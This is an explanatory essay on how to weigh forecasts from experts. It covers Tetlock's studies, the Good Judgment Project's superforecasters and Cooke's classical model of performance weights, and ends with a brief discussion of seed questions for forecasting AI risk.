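A better defence of hedgehogs is that they are more likely to predict the really surprising events. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and Gardner accept that hedgehogs make a disproportionate share of these correct predictions, but also raise many false alarms. Whether the correct predictions justify the false alarms depends on how much worse it is to miss a disaster than to prepare for one that never comes.

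Foxes have weaknesses too. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts about the future of Canada, then split the possibilities into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and economic downturns. The probabilities should still have added up to 1, but the total averaged 1.58 across all experts and 2.09 among foxes. Foxes can imagine many ways for something to happen and find each fairly plausible. Even after they adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

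### Does the study show that people should ignore experts?

The average expert narrowly beat chance and easily beat the undergraduates, but many readers took the book to show that experts are no better than chance. Tetlock has since complained that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did, although his own jokes comparing experts to chimps probably encouraged them.

The undergraduates matter because people who stop listening to experts seldom consult a statistical model and are more likely to rely on their own impressions or a politician's. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* includes the question of why the Berkeley students were worse than chimps. Even an overconfident expert would therefore be an improvement for someone who knows as little as those students did.

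During the Brexit referendum campaign, the politician Michael Gove cited the book as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed leaving the EU. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that using it to justify not listening to them was a "somewhat dangerous misreading". He thought ignoring them completely was dangerous, though he didn't claim that they would turn out to be right. The study is a reason to be less sure of a forecast that an expert gives a 90% chance, but not a reason to believe the opposite.

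### Were the questions fair?

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's questions were too hard. In *Tackling Tetlock*, an essay on the book published on Bet On It, he points out that Tetlock left out questions experts would consider dumb. Experts often agree on the answers to such questions. Economists may agree about the effects of a tariff but disagree about next year's growth, so a study limited to questions about growth will miss much of what they know.

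The answer options also helped the chimp, because they were already divided into sensible ranges. Nobody had to work out that an economy wouldn't grow by a million per cent, so experts got no credit for knowing which ranges were sensible.

This objection weakens the comparison with chance more than it weakens the other comparisons. Simple extrapolation was tested on the same hard questions and still did slightly better than the experts. The objection may also explain some of the similarity between specialists and people from other fields, since specialists would probably have a larger advantage on questions that are settled in their field. But people mostly need to weigh experts against one another on questions where the experts disagree, and Tetlock asked questions of that kind.

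Another objection is that the experts had little reason to try hard. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part, and there were no public winners or losers. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that the study was not designed to get the experts' best performance. Many answers may have been quick guesses. But if specialist knowledge helps with forecasting, even a specialist's quick guess should be better than an outsider's, and on most topics the specialists did no better.

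Some critics argue that forecasting is the wrong test of expertise. The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2010) describes expertise as an unusual accumulation of facts, without a reliable way to turn them into predictions. The economist John Cochrane, writing in Cato Unbound, argues that economists mostly study what would happen if a government adopted a policy, and that hedgehogs are good at this. His example is Milton Friedman, who used a few simple principles in 1968 to argue that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down.

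Tetlock and Gardner replied that forecasts of this kind are very hard to check. If a government adopts something close to the policy and the predicted result doesn't follow, the forecaster can say it wasn't quite the right policy. They also doubted that experts are any better at predicting the effects of policies, but agreed that somebody should test this. One success by Friedman doesn't settle the matter, because nobody has counted the equally confident economists who relied on simple principles and were wrong.

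Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that experts are very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. Someone organising a forecast could therefore ask experts to write the questions and explain the evidence, without giving their probabilities extra weight.

### What the study implies for weights

The undergraduates in Tetlock's study did so badly that forecasts from people who know little about world affairs should get little or no weight. Among people who know more, a doctorate, a senior post or another ten years in the field is a poor reason to give one person's forecast more weight than another's. A specialist's forecast deserves extra weight where there is evidence that specialists do better on that kind of question. There is tentative evidence of this for nuclear proliferation.

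Fame may even be a reason for caution. Tetlock found that people who gave balanced arguments were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent in the media (a correlation of 0.28). Overconfident people may attract journalists or seek them out. Either way, the people a layperson hears most often are unlikely to be the best forecasters.

Thinking style is a better guide than rank, but a correlation of 0.37 corresponds to only about 14% of the variation in overconfidence, so many balanced thinkers will still be overconfident. Style is also easy to fake, since anyone who knows that foxes get more weight can answer the questionnaire like one. A record of scored forecasts is harder to fake, and in a later tournament that Tetlock helped run, the best forecasters from one year stayed ahead in the next.

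Thinking style matters less when many forecasts are combined. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes, and the hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. Hedgehogs make large errors, but those with opposing theories make them in opposite directions, so the errors partly cancel. They wouldn't cancel in a panel whose members all held the same theory.

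When Tschoegl worked as an economic forecaster in Tokyo, he saw investors do something similar. Fund managers didn't have time to talk to everyone, so they looked for a small group that would give them a central estimate and a sense of the range. He and Armstrong summarise the approach as talking to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then averaging their forecasts. They also recommend combining experts' forecasts with those of simple models, even when one of the two is more accurate by itself.

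## Do specialists forecast better than skilled generalists in other fields?

Tetlock's first study did not include amateurs chosen for their skill at forecasting, because nobody had yet identified such people. A tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, made it possible to find them. Five university-based teams competed to forecast world events, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. Its volunteers made more than a million forecasts on over 500 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012.

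### How the project found superforecasters

The volunteers were generalists but not typical members of the public. They needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests before starting, and almost two-thirds had postgraduate training.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. In the first year, the project randomly assigned about 2,200 people to 12 groups. The groups differed in their training and in whether people worked alone, worked alone but saw other people's forecasts, worked in teams, or traded in a prediction market. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. At the end of the year, the project took the five most accurate people from each group, called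 these 60 superforecasters, and put them in five teams of 12.

In the second year, the 60 beat every other group by a wide margin. If they had just been lucky in the first, their results should have fallen back towards the average. The scores below are for questions that stayed open for at least a month. They use the original version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

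| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last.

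About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019). Among all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. With that correlation, people who are two standard deviations better than average one year should be about 1.3 standard deviations better the next, so the superforecasters' lead should have shrunk somewhat even if much of it came from skill. It probably held up because they now had excellent teammates and a title to live up to, and because they made more forecasts per question (an average of 7.8, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams).

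Working in elite teams can't fully explain superforecasters' advantage. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared superforecasters who traded individually in a prediction market with a crowd of ordinary forecasters about three times as large. The superforecasters' market was more accurate.

### Where did the accuracy come from?

Tetlock and colleagues credit the project's success mainly to four things. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters gave it an advantage of roughly 10% over the other teams. Training, which took about 45 minutes, improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did working in teams or markets instead of alone. Better statistical methods of combining forecasts gave a 35% gain over a simple average. These figures have different baselines, so they can't be added. In the middle weeks of a question, superforecaster teams had about a third less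 error than trained ordinary teams, but this reflects both who was on the teams and how they worked.

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the most successful way of combining forecasts, which gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had been accurate or put in more effort. It took the geometric mean of the odds and then raised the result to a power estimated from earlier data. For example, if the mean corresponds to a probability of 70%, the odds are 2.33, and squaring them gives 5.44, or a probability of 84%. Satopää and Ungar recommend this kind of adjustment, but AI Impacts notes that it is still controversial, and one expert it interviewed thought its success in the tournament had been a fluke. The adjustment also helped much less with superforecasters, whose forecasts were already good.

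Superforecasters' advantage came more from consistency than from extra information. The blog Entropic Thoughts summarises a study that separates forecasting errors into bias, lack of information, and noise, which is random variation in people's judgements. Superforecasters had an error score of 0.08, compared with 0.21 for untrained people working alone. Less noise accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.13 difference, more information for 0.03 and less bias for 0.02. This resembles the finding that simple formulas can beat the clinicians they imitate.

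In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found that, among 743 participants, those with more political knowledge were still more accurate, as were those who scored higher on intelligence and open-mindedness. Spending longer on a forecast and updating it more often also went with greater accuracy. Some questions depended on details that casual readers would miss. For instance, someone who knew only that most countries supported recognising a Palestinian state might have expected the United Nations to do so soon, without realising how easily members of the Security Council could delay a vote.

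The same paper points out that political forecasting has several features that Shanteau associated with poor judgement, including a changing environment and slow feedback. Forecasters' skill persisted anyway, perhaps partly because the tournament gave them clear scores on many questions, which political professionals rarely receive. But the questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, so the results don't show that anyone can forecast decades ahead.

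### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

In November 2013, David Ignatius reported in the Washington Post that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read secret data. The claim spread widely. In *Superforecasters*, published by the company Good Judgment, Karvetski (2021) says these forecasters were over 30% more accurate than analysts forecasting the same events.

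The usual source for this claim is an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. The study can't fully explain the figure in Ignatius's article, because fewer than 20% of its questions had closed when the article appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for Good Judgment, say they don't know what Ignatius had seen.

Goldstein and colleagues compared two sets of forecasts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. One set came from an internal prediction market where intelligence analysts traded on the questions, and the other came from the Good Judgment Project's most accurate method of combining forecasts. The market scored 0.23 and the project's method scored 0.15, which is 34.7% lower before rounding.

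The project's method used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters, so this was not a comparison between superforecasters and analysts. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, made the same mistake in their review of the evidence, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), and corrected it after readers objected. The analysts also weren't necessarily specialists in what they were forecasting. Christian Ruhl pointed out in a comment on the review that they chose their own questions, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the value of the rouble.

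Most of the gap may come from how the forecasts were combined. The project gave more weight to people with good records and made the combined forecast more extreme, while the analysts' forecast was the price in a market that apparently had little trading. The project also ran a prediction market for volunteers, which allows a fairer comparison. In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin put the volunteers' advantage in that comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

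A 10% advantage would give the volunteers' market a score of about 0.21. On that estimate, roughly 70% of the gap between 0.23 and 0.15 separates the project's two methods of combining volunteers' forecasts, and only 30% separates the volunteers' market from the analysts' market. A simple average of volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Nobody knows how accurate the analysts' forecasts would have been if the researchers had combined them by the better method.

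Good Judgment's executives offer indirect evidence for superforecasters. In the tournament's fourth year, a market of only superforecasters was about as accurate as the method that had beaten the analysts in the third year. But the fourth-year comparison used different questions from the third-year one and did not include the analysts' market.

Even so, volunteers with public information roughly matched professionals who had access to secrets. They can't do this on every question. US intelligence was warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in early December 2021, while users of the public forecasting site Metaculus did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February 2022. This is one case, chosen in hindsight, but it shows that specialists' private information can matter a great deal.

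### Skilled forecasters against domain experts

Leech and Yagudin looked for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts and found surprisingly few. In some, the experts had goals other than accuracy or were too few to produce a good combined forecast. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

Only one project, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, using 217 questions about infectious diseases. Experienced forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the experts, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. The experts had all volunteered to make forecasts, so they may have been better at it than most people in their field.

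These results suggest that a few months of practice can make up for much of what a generalist doesn't know about disease outbreaks. That is less likely in a subject where outsiders can't understand the question. Leech and Yagudin give research mathematics as an example. In their review, they estimated a 40% chance that expertise helps significantly in complex subjects such as machine learning.

### Specialists against people who know less

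Experts usually have a clearer advantage over untrained laypeople. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 experts (including epidemiologists and statisticians) and 2,086 laypeople in Britain in April 2020. Everyone made four predictions about the pandemic's effects by the end of the year and, for each, gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

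The experts were more accurate and better calibrated than the laypeople, even the quarter who scored highest on a numeracy test. But they still badly underestimated the pandemic. Their median forecast was 30,000 deaths in Britain, compared with 25,000 for laypeople, and the true figure was about 75,000. On average, the experts' ranges contained 1.8 of the four true answers, whereas well-calibrated ranges would have contained three.

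The study shows that knowledge of epidemics helped when most people had never had to think about one. Specialist knowledge may also help with other unfamiliar subjects. But the laypeople had no forecasting record, so the result doesn't show that experts would beat skilled generalists. According to Leech and Yagudin, Metaculus users predicted American cases and deaths more accurately than a panel of experts did.

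Academics also had an advantage when predicting the results of an experiment, but the advantage depended on what they had to predict. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) describes an experiment in which nearly 10,000 online workers scored points by alternately pressing two keys for ten minutes. Different groups had different incentives, such as payment for points, donations to charity, or information about how others had done. The researchers told 208 academics the results for three incentives and asked them to predict the average score for each of 15 others. They also asked students and online workers to predict these scores.

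The academics predicted the scores more accurately than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives by effectiveness. Someone choosing an incentive may need only the ranking, and the academics' extra knowledge adds little to that.

DellaVigna and Pope also used signs such as effort, confidence and accuracy on some predictions to identify non-experts who outperformed the academics on others. The same approach is likely to work elsewhere if outsiders can understand the task and have some results to start from. In their study, everyone knew roughly how many points a person could score in ten minutes. In a more technical field, that sense of scale might require years of training.

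### Differences among specialists

The academics with more citations, higher rank or experience with similar experiments were no more accurate than the others. Their field of study made no difference either. Similarly, in workshops run by Burgman and colleagues, status and peer ratings barely predicted accuracy on factual questions.

Part of the explanation is statistical. Suppose knowledge and accuracy have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population, but knowledge varies only a third as much among specialists. If the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation among specialists falls to about 0.19. Knowledge may therefore matter a lot for forecasting, even if knowing which of two professors knows more is little help in predicting which will forecast better.

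Burgman and colleagues' findings are most relevant to organisers choosing among people who already work in the same field. Every participant was a specialist, so the findings don't show that specialists are no better than beginners. The questions also had answers that someone could already look up, and status might be more informative about forecasts that depend on understanding how a system works.

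Averaging the specialists' forecasts helped much more than choosing the most distinguished specialists. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the academics' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, so it didn't matter much that nobody could tell from a CV who the best forecasters were. Averaging would help less with forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, because most of the experts erred in the same direction.

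### Specialists against simple models

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested whether social scientists could predict changes in subjects they commonly study, including political polarisation, life satisfaction, and racial and gender bias. Teams received past data and forecast each month of the following year. In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 sets of forecasts. Six months later, 120 teams submitted 546 sets in a second tournament, where earlier participants could update their forecasts.

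On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models. One model predicted a return to the historical average, another used a random walk, which forecasts the latest value, and a third extended a straight line through the data. The social scientists also did no better than the combined forecast of 802 members of the public. A combined forecast is usually more accurate than a typical individual's, so this doesn't mean that an ordinary person could match a social scientist.

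Teams in this study did forecast more accurately if they had experts on the particular topic or included people from several disciplines. They also did better if they used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data. These are correlations, so the more accurate teams may have differed in other ways. Still, a sociologist's general training seems less useful for predicting polarisation than specific knowledge of polarisation.

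Simple models are a good standard for anything that researchers have measured the same way for years, at least when the forecast covers only the next few months. They are less useful for an event with no past cases, because there may be no data to average or extend. Experts could have a larger advantage there, but they could also do just as badly as the models. The tournaments covered the first year or so of the pandemic, which may have made it unusually hard for social scientists to show what they knew.

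### Choosing between an expert and a proven forecaster

Even if the best expert in a field would beat the best generalist, an organiser may not be able to tell who that expert is. Leech and Yagudin point out that the practical choice may be between an average expert and an excellent forecaster, because forecasters have public scores while experts usually have only publications and job titles. Their argument holds only if the forecaster's record is relevant to the new question.

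Organisers can also look for experts with forecasting experience, who did best on the disease questions. If there are too few of them, organisers can train other experts in forecasting and score their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's training took less than an hour, and its benefits lasted for the rest of the forecasting year.

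## Can test questions set the weights, and do such weights beat a simple average?

Many experts have no record of scored forecasts, but an organiser can create a short one by giving them a test. The best-known way of turning the results into weights is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. Governments and companies have since used it for questions about nuclear safety, food-borne disease and volcanoes.

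The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, but the experts do not. For experts on the steel industry, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) suggests asking what share of American pig iron Indiana consumed in a given period. Few people would remember the figure, but an expert should be able to give a sensible range.

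### How the classical model works

For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An expert who answers 10, 20 and 40 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 10, a 50% chance that it is below 20, and a 5% chance that it is above 40. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest.

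The calibration score measures how well the observed shares match the expected ones. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* defines it as the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as

2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

where N is the number of questions, s is the observed share in each bin and p is the expected share. The sum is called the relative entropy, and it is zero when the shares match exactly. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

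Suppose there are ten seed questions, and the true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across expert A's four bins. The formula gives 20 × (0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln 0.889) = 0.89, and the calibration score is 0.83. For expert C, the true answers fall 4, 1, 2 and 3, so seven lie outside C's ranges, which should miss only one in ten. The formula gives 21.1, and the score is about 0.0001.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst sets an overall range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, usually with 10% added at each end. The score measures how far the expert's distribution is from a flat one over that range, again using relative entropy, and is averaged over all questions. If the overall range is 0 to 100, an expert who gives 20, 50 and 80 as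 the percentile values scores 0.23, while one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The table adds expert B, who is moderately overconfident. It assumes that A always gives the wider ranges from the example and that B and C give the narrower ones.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
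|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 62% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 38% |
| C | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 0.0001 | 1.15 | 0.0001 | 0.04% |

Narrow ranges partly make up for B's overconfidence but can't make up for C's. Calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands within a panel, while information scores differ much less, so calibration mostly determines the weights.

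The last step is to set a cut-off and give no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below it. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. Any cut-off between 0.0001 and 0.10 would remove C, and a higher one could leave A with all the weight. The cut-off also ensures that, in the long run, experts get the best score by giving their honest percentiles.

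The model then averages the experts' whole distributions, not their percentiles. If one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles produces a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps most of the probability in the two ranges the experts gave.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

Performance weights should do well on the seed questions used to set them. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) found that performance weights beat equal weights on those questions in 32 of 33 professional studies. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using about 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen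 by chance about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi added 16 newer studies, bringing the total to 49, and found that performance weights beat a simple average in 42 of them. Cooke co-wrote both papers, but other researchers wrote the code for the cross-validation.

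Performance weights had a much smaller advantage on new questions. In the 33 studies, their combined score was typically 3.4 times as high as that of equal weights on the original questions, but only 1.4 times as high on new ones. The advantage on new questions came entirely from narrower ranges. Across the 49 studies, performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43 on new questions, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Someone may therefore prefer equal weights if they mainly need ranges that contain the truth, or performance weights if they can't make a decision with very wide ranges.

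Earlier tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen, who first asked how the weights did on new questions, found that they beat a simple average in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found no significant difference between the two across 40 studies. All three researchers removed one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest, and tested them on the removed question.

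Cooke objects that this method is biased against performance weights, and Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight, so the combined forecast gives tails only a 32% chance when it is tested on the missing tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the weights always shift towards the expert who is wrong about the missing toss. The bias is real, although the example exaggerates it by making the experts equally good.

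### Is the test fair?

The cross-validation studies score each method by calibration times information, the same measure the classical model uses to set its weights. Equal weights might do better under another measure, such as the distance between the central estimate and the truth. Colson and Cooke cite Justin Eggstaff and colleagues' analysis of older studies, in which performance weights gave a closer estimate than equal weights in 74% of 75 million predictions. The number of predictions is less impressive than it sounds, because they came from splitting the seed questions of 62 studies in every possible way.

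Cooke and colleagues also measured how far the estimates were from the true values. The simplest method, averaging the experts' medians, had a typical error 1.46 times as large as that of equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times as large as that of performance-weighted ones. Performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weights, even though they were tested on the same questions used to set them. Most of the improvement came from averaging distributions instead of medians. For example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, and the average of their medians was 533. The medians of the combined distributions were close to 200 with either kind of weight.

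A harder problem is that seed questions are only a substitute for the questions that matter. Organisers consult experts on those questions because nobody knows the answers, and often nobody ever finds out. Cross-validation shows that the weights carry over from some seed questions to others, but it doesn't test whether they carry over to the questions that matter.

The case for the weights is stronger when the seed questions resemble the forecasting questions. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (Barons and Aspinall, 2019), ten specialists forecast how much food prices would change by June 2020 if Britain left the EU in March 2019, and the seed questions were about past changes in food prices. But leaving without a trade deal had no precedent, so an expert who understood ordinary price changes might not have understood the ones it would cause. Nobody could check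 the forecasts directly, because Britain did not leave in March 2019.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubted that a short test could measure expertise well enough to set weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites their estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, while many studies have only about ten test questions. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had left out extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could show whether unequal weights are useful.

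Both sides are partly right, because large differences are much easier to detect than small ones. Suppose one expert's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time and another's contain it only 50% of the time. Over ten questions, the worse expert has a 3% chance of capturing at least as many true answers as the better one. If the worse expert's ranges instead contain the truth 80% of the time, that chance rises to 38%. Ten questions are therefore enough to identify badly overconfident experts, but not to rank the good ones reliably.

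Many experts are badly overconfident. Only 140 of the 530 experts in the 49 studies scored at least 0.05 on calibration, a level that about 95% of perfectly calibrated experts would reach.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. They made 1,000 shuffled versions of each panel by shuffling the answers to each question among its members, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of different people's answers. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have been higher than 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It was higher in 20. Real differences can still be too hard to measure with the questions available, so this result doesn't rule out that equal weights are as good as performance weights, though Cooke and colleagues argue that it does.

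### What if the seed questions are related?

The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines what happens when they are not. In one study, the questions included the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight world regions in 2016. An unexpected worldwide rise in terrorism could push many of the answers above the experts' ranges, and the formula would count this single surprise as several separate mistakes.

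In the most extreme case in Calleo's simulations, with 100 strongly related questions, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only about 5% should have. With ten questions, the figure was at most 14%. Calleo estimated that in three real studies of violence, conflict and the economy, 18 to 21 seed questions held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the estimates varied with the assumptions.

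A simple correction is to replace N in the formula with this smaller effective number. If the ten questions in the table count as only six, A's calibration score rises from 0.83 to 0.91, B's from 0.10 to 0.29 and C's from 0.0001 to 0.005. With the same answers, B now gets 61% of the weight and A gets 38%.

Related questions also make cross-validation less convincing. Random splits put some related questions in the set that determines the weights and others in the set that tests the weights. An expert who happened to expect the rise in terrorism then does well on both sets. Calleo recommends keeping related questions on the same side of each split, but Colson and Cooke did not do this.

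The correction makes the calibration score easier to interpret, but it did not improve the combined forecasts in Calleo's simulations. The cut-off had a larger effect, because it gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts and so lost most of the benefit of averaging. With the cut-off, performance weights produced errors on new questions between 6% lower and 1% higher than equal weights did, compared with 16% to 19% lower without it.

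### Why are equal weights hard to beat?

Equal weights ignore differences in skill, but they don't have to be estimated. Performance weights do, so they reflect luck as well as skill. A perfectly calibrated expert's calibration score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So if two such experts are equally informative, there is about a 50% chance that one will get more than twice the other's weight.

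The weights can also change completely when a few questions are removed. Cooke and colleagues describe a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. They calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions, and eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

Suppose two experts make independent errors, and the average squared error is 1 for the better expert and 2 for the other. Equal weights give an average squared error of 0.75. The ideal weights, two to one in favour of the better expert, reduce it to 0.67, but giving the double weight to the wrong expert raises it to 1. The possible increase in error is three times the possible reduction, so the organiser has to identify the better expert more than 75% of the time to benefit from unequal weights.

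If the errors follow a normal distribution, the better expert has the better record on four test questions 74% of the time, and equal weights do slightly better than unequal ones. On ten questions, the better expert has the better record 86% of the time, and unequal weights reduce the average squared error by about 5%.

Shared errors limit the benefit further, because no set of weights can remove a mistake that every expert makes. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, studied 40 panels with 698 experts and found an average correlation of 0.39 between where the true answers fell in different experts' distributions. Suppose, as an illustration, that 39% of each expert's average squared error is common to everyone and the rest is independent. Averaging ten experts equally then reduces the squared error to 45% of a single expert's. Different weights can affect only 6 of those 45 percentage points,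 because the other 39 are shared.

Unequal weights help more when some members are much better than others. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tested this with panels of AI language models answering difficult multiple-choice questions. They set the weights from test questions, as the classical model does, but used a different scoring rule. The weights raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.0% for three similarly capable models, and from 83.8% to 87.8% for seven models of mixed quality. But the best model in the mixed panel got 88.0% alone, so the weights mainly reduced the harm from including weaker models.

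The quality of the best expert matters in human panels too. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights had a larger advantage when a panel's best expert was well calibrated. They suggest using equal weights in a study where performance weights do better than equal weights on the original seed questions but worse in cross-validation.

### Other ways to favour better forecasters

In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015), David Budescu and Eva Chen weight people by how much they improve the group's forecast. The method scores the group's average with and without each person, and the difference is that person's contribution. People with a negative average contribution get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to their average contribution.

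This method can separate people whose individual scores are identical. Suppose two people give each of two events an 80% chance, a third gives each a 20% chance, and only one of the events happens. All three have an average Brier score of 0.34. But including the third person improves the score of the group's average forecast by 0.08, while including either of the others worsens it by 0.01, because those two duplicate each other's errors. The method would therefore give the third person all the weight. Two questions are too few to justify that, so this method also needs a long record. Budescu and Chen had one, with 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events. Their weights beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy.

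Choosing a small group and averaging its members equally requires less information than setting a weight for each person. Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2014) tested this approach in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, using simulations and 90 existing datasets. They ranked people by a sign of ability, such as accuracy on a few recent questions, and averaged the top five. This average worked well in a wide range of conditions, while averaging everyone and following one person each failed in some of them.

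Five people give most of the benefit of averaging. If their errors are independent and equally large, an average of five removes 80% of the squared error, and an average of 50 removes 98%. The organiser also only has to decide who belongs in the group, so small errors in measuring skill matter less than when every score becomes a weight. The Good Judgment Project did something similar on a larger scale by selecting superforecasters, which, as Colson and Cooke point out, effectively gave about 98% of the participants no weight.

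Organisers can also ask people how much they know and give more weight to those who claim to know more. This takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it helps is weak. In the workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, experts' ratings of themselves and one another barely predicted their accuracy.

One version of the classical model uses a subtler kind of self-rating. It calculates a separate information score for each question, so experts get more weight on questions where they give narrower ranges. Compared with fixed weights, this improved the combined score in 14 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, made no difference in 13 and lowered it in 6. These results come from the questions that set the weights. On the real questions, an expert who wanted more influence could give narrower ranges without changing their calibration score from the seed questions.

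Discussion can also reveal who knows most about a question. Williams and colleagues compared equal weights and the classical model with the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which experts give individual answers, discuss them, and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe. All three methods beat the individual experts, and the Sheffield method did best. This was a single study about a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease, so it is weak evidence about which method is generally better.

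### What would a seed question about AI risk have to be?

A seed question about AI risk should require some of the same reasoning as the long-run forecast. Someone estimating the chance of extinction has to consider how capable AI will become, whether people will keep control of it, and how governments will respond. Short-run AI results, such as test scores, could supply questions about capability but not about control or government responses.

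The questions would also have to be reasonably independent. If AI improves faster than expected, scores on many different tests may rise together, and a hundred questions about them could in effect test only whether forecasters anticipated the faster progress. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can be worth more than about 15 independent ones.

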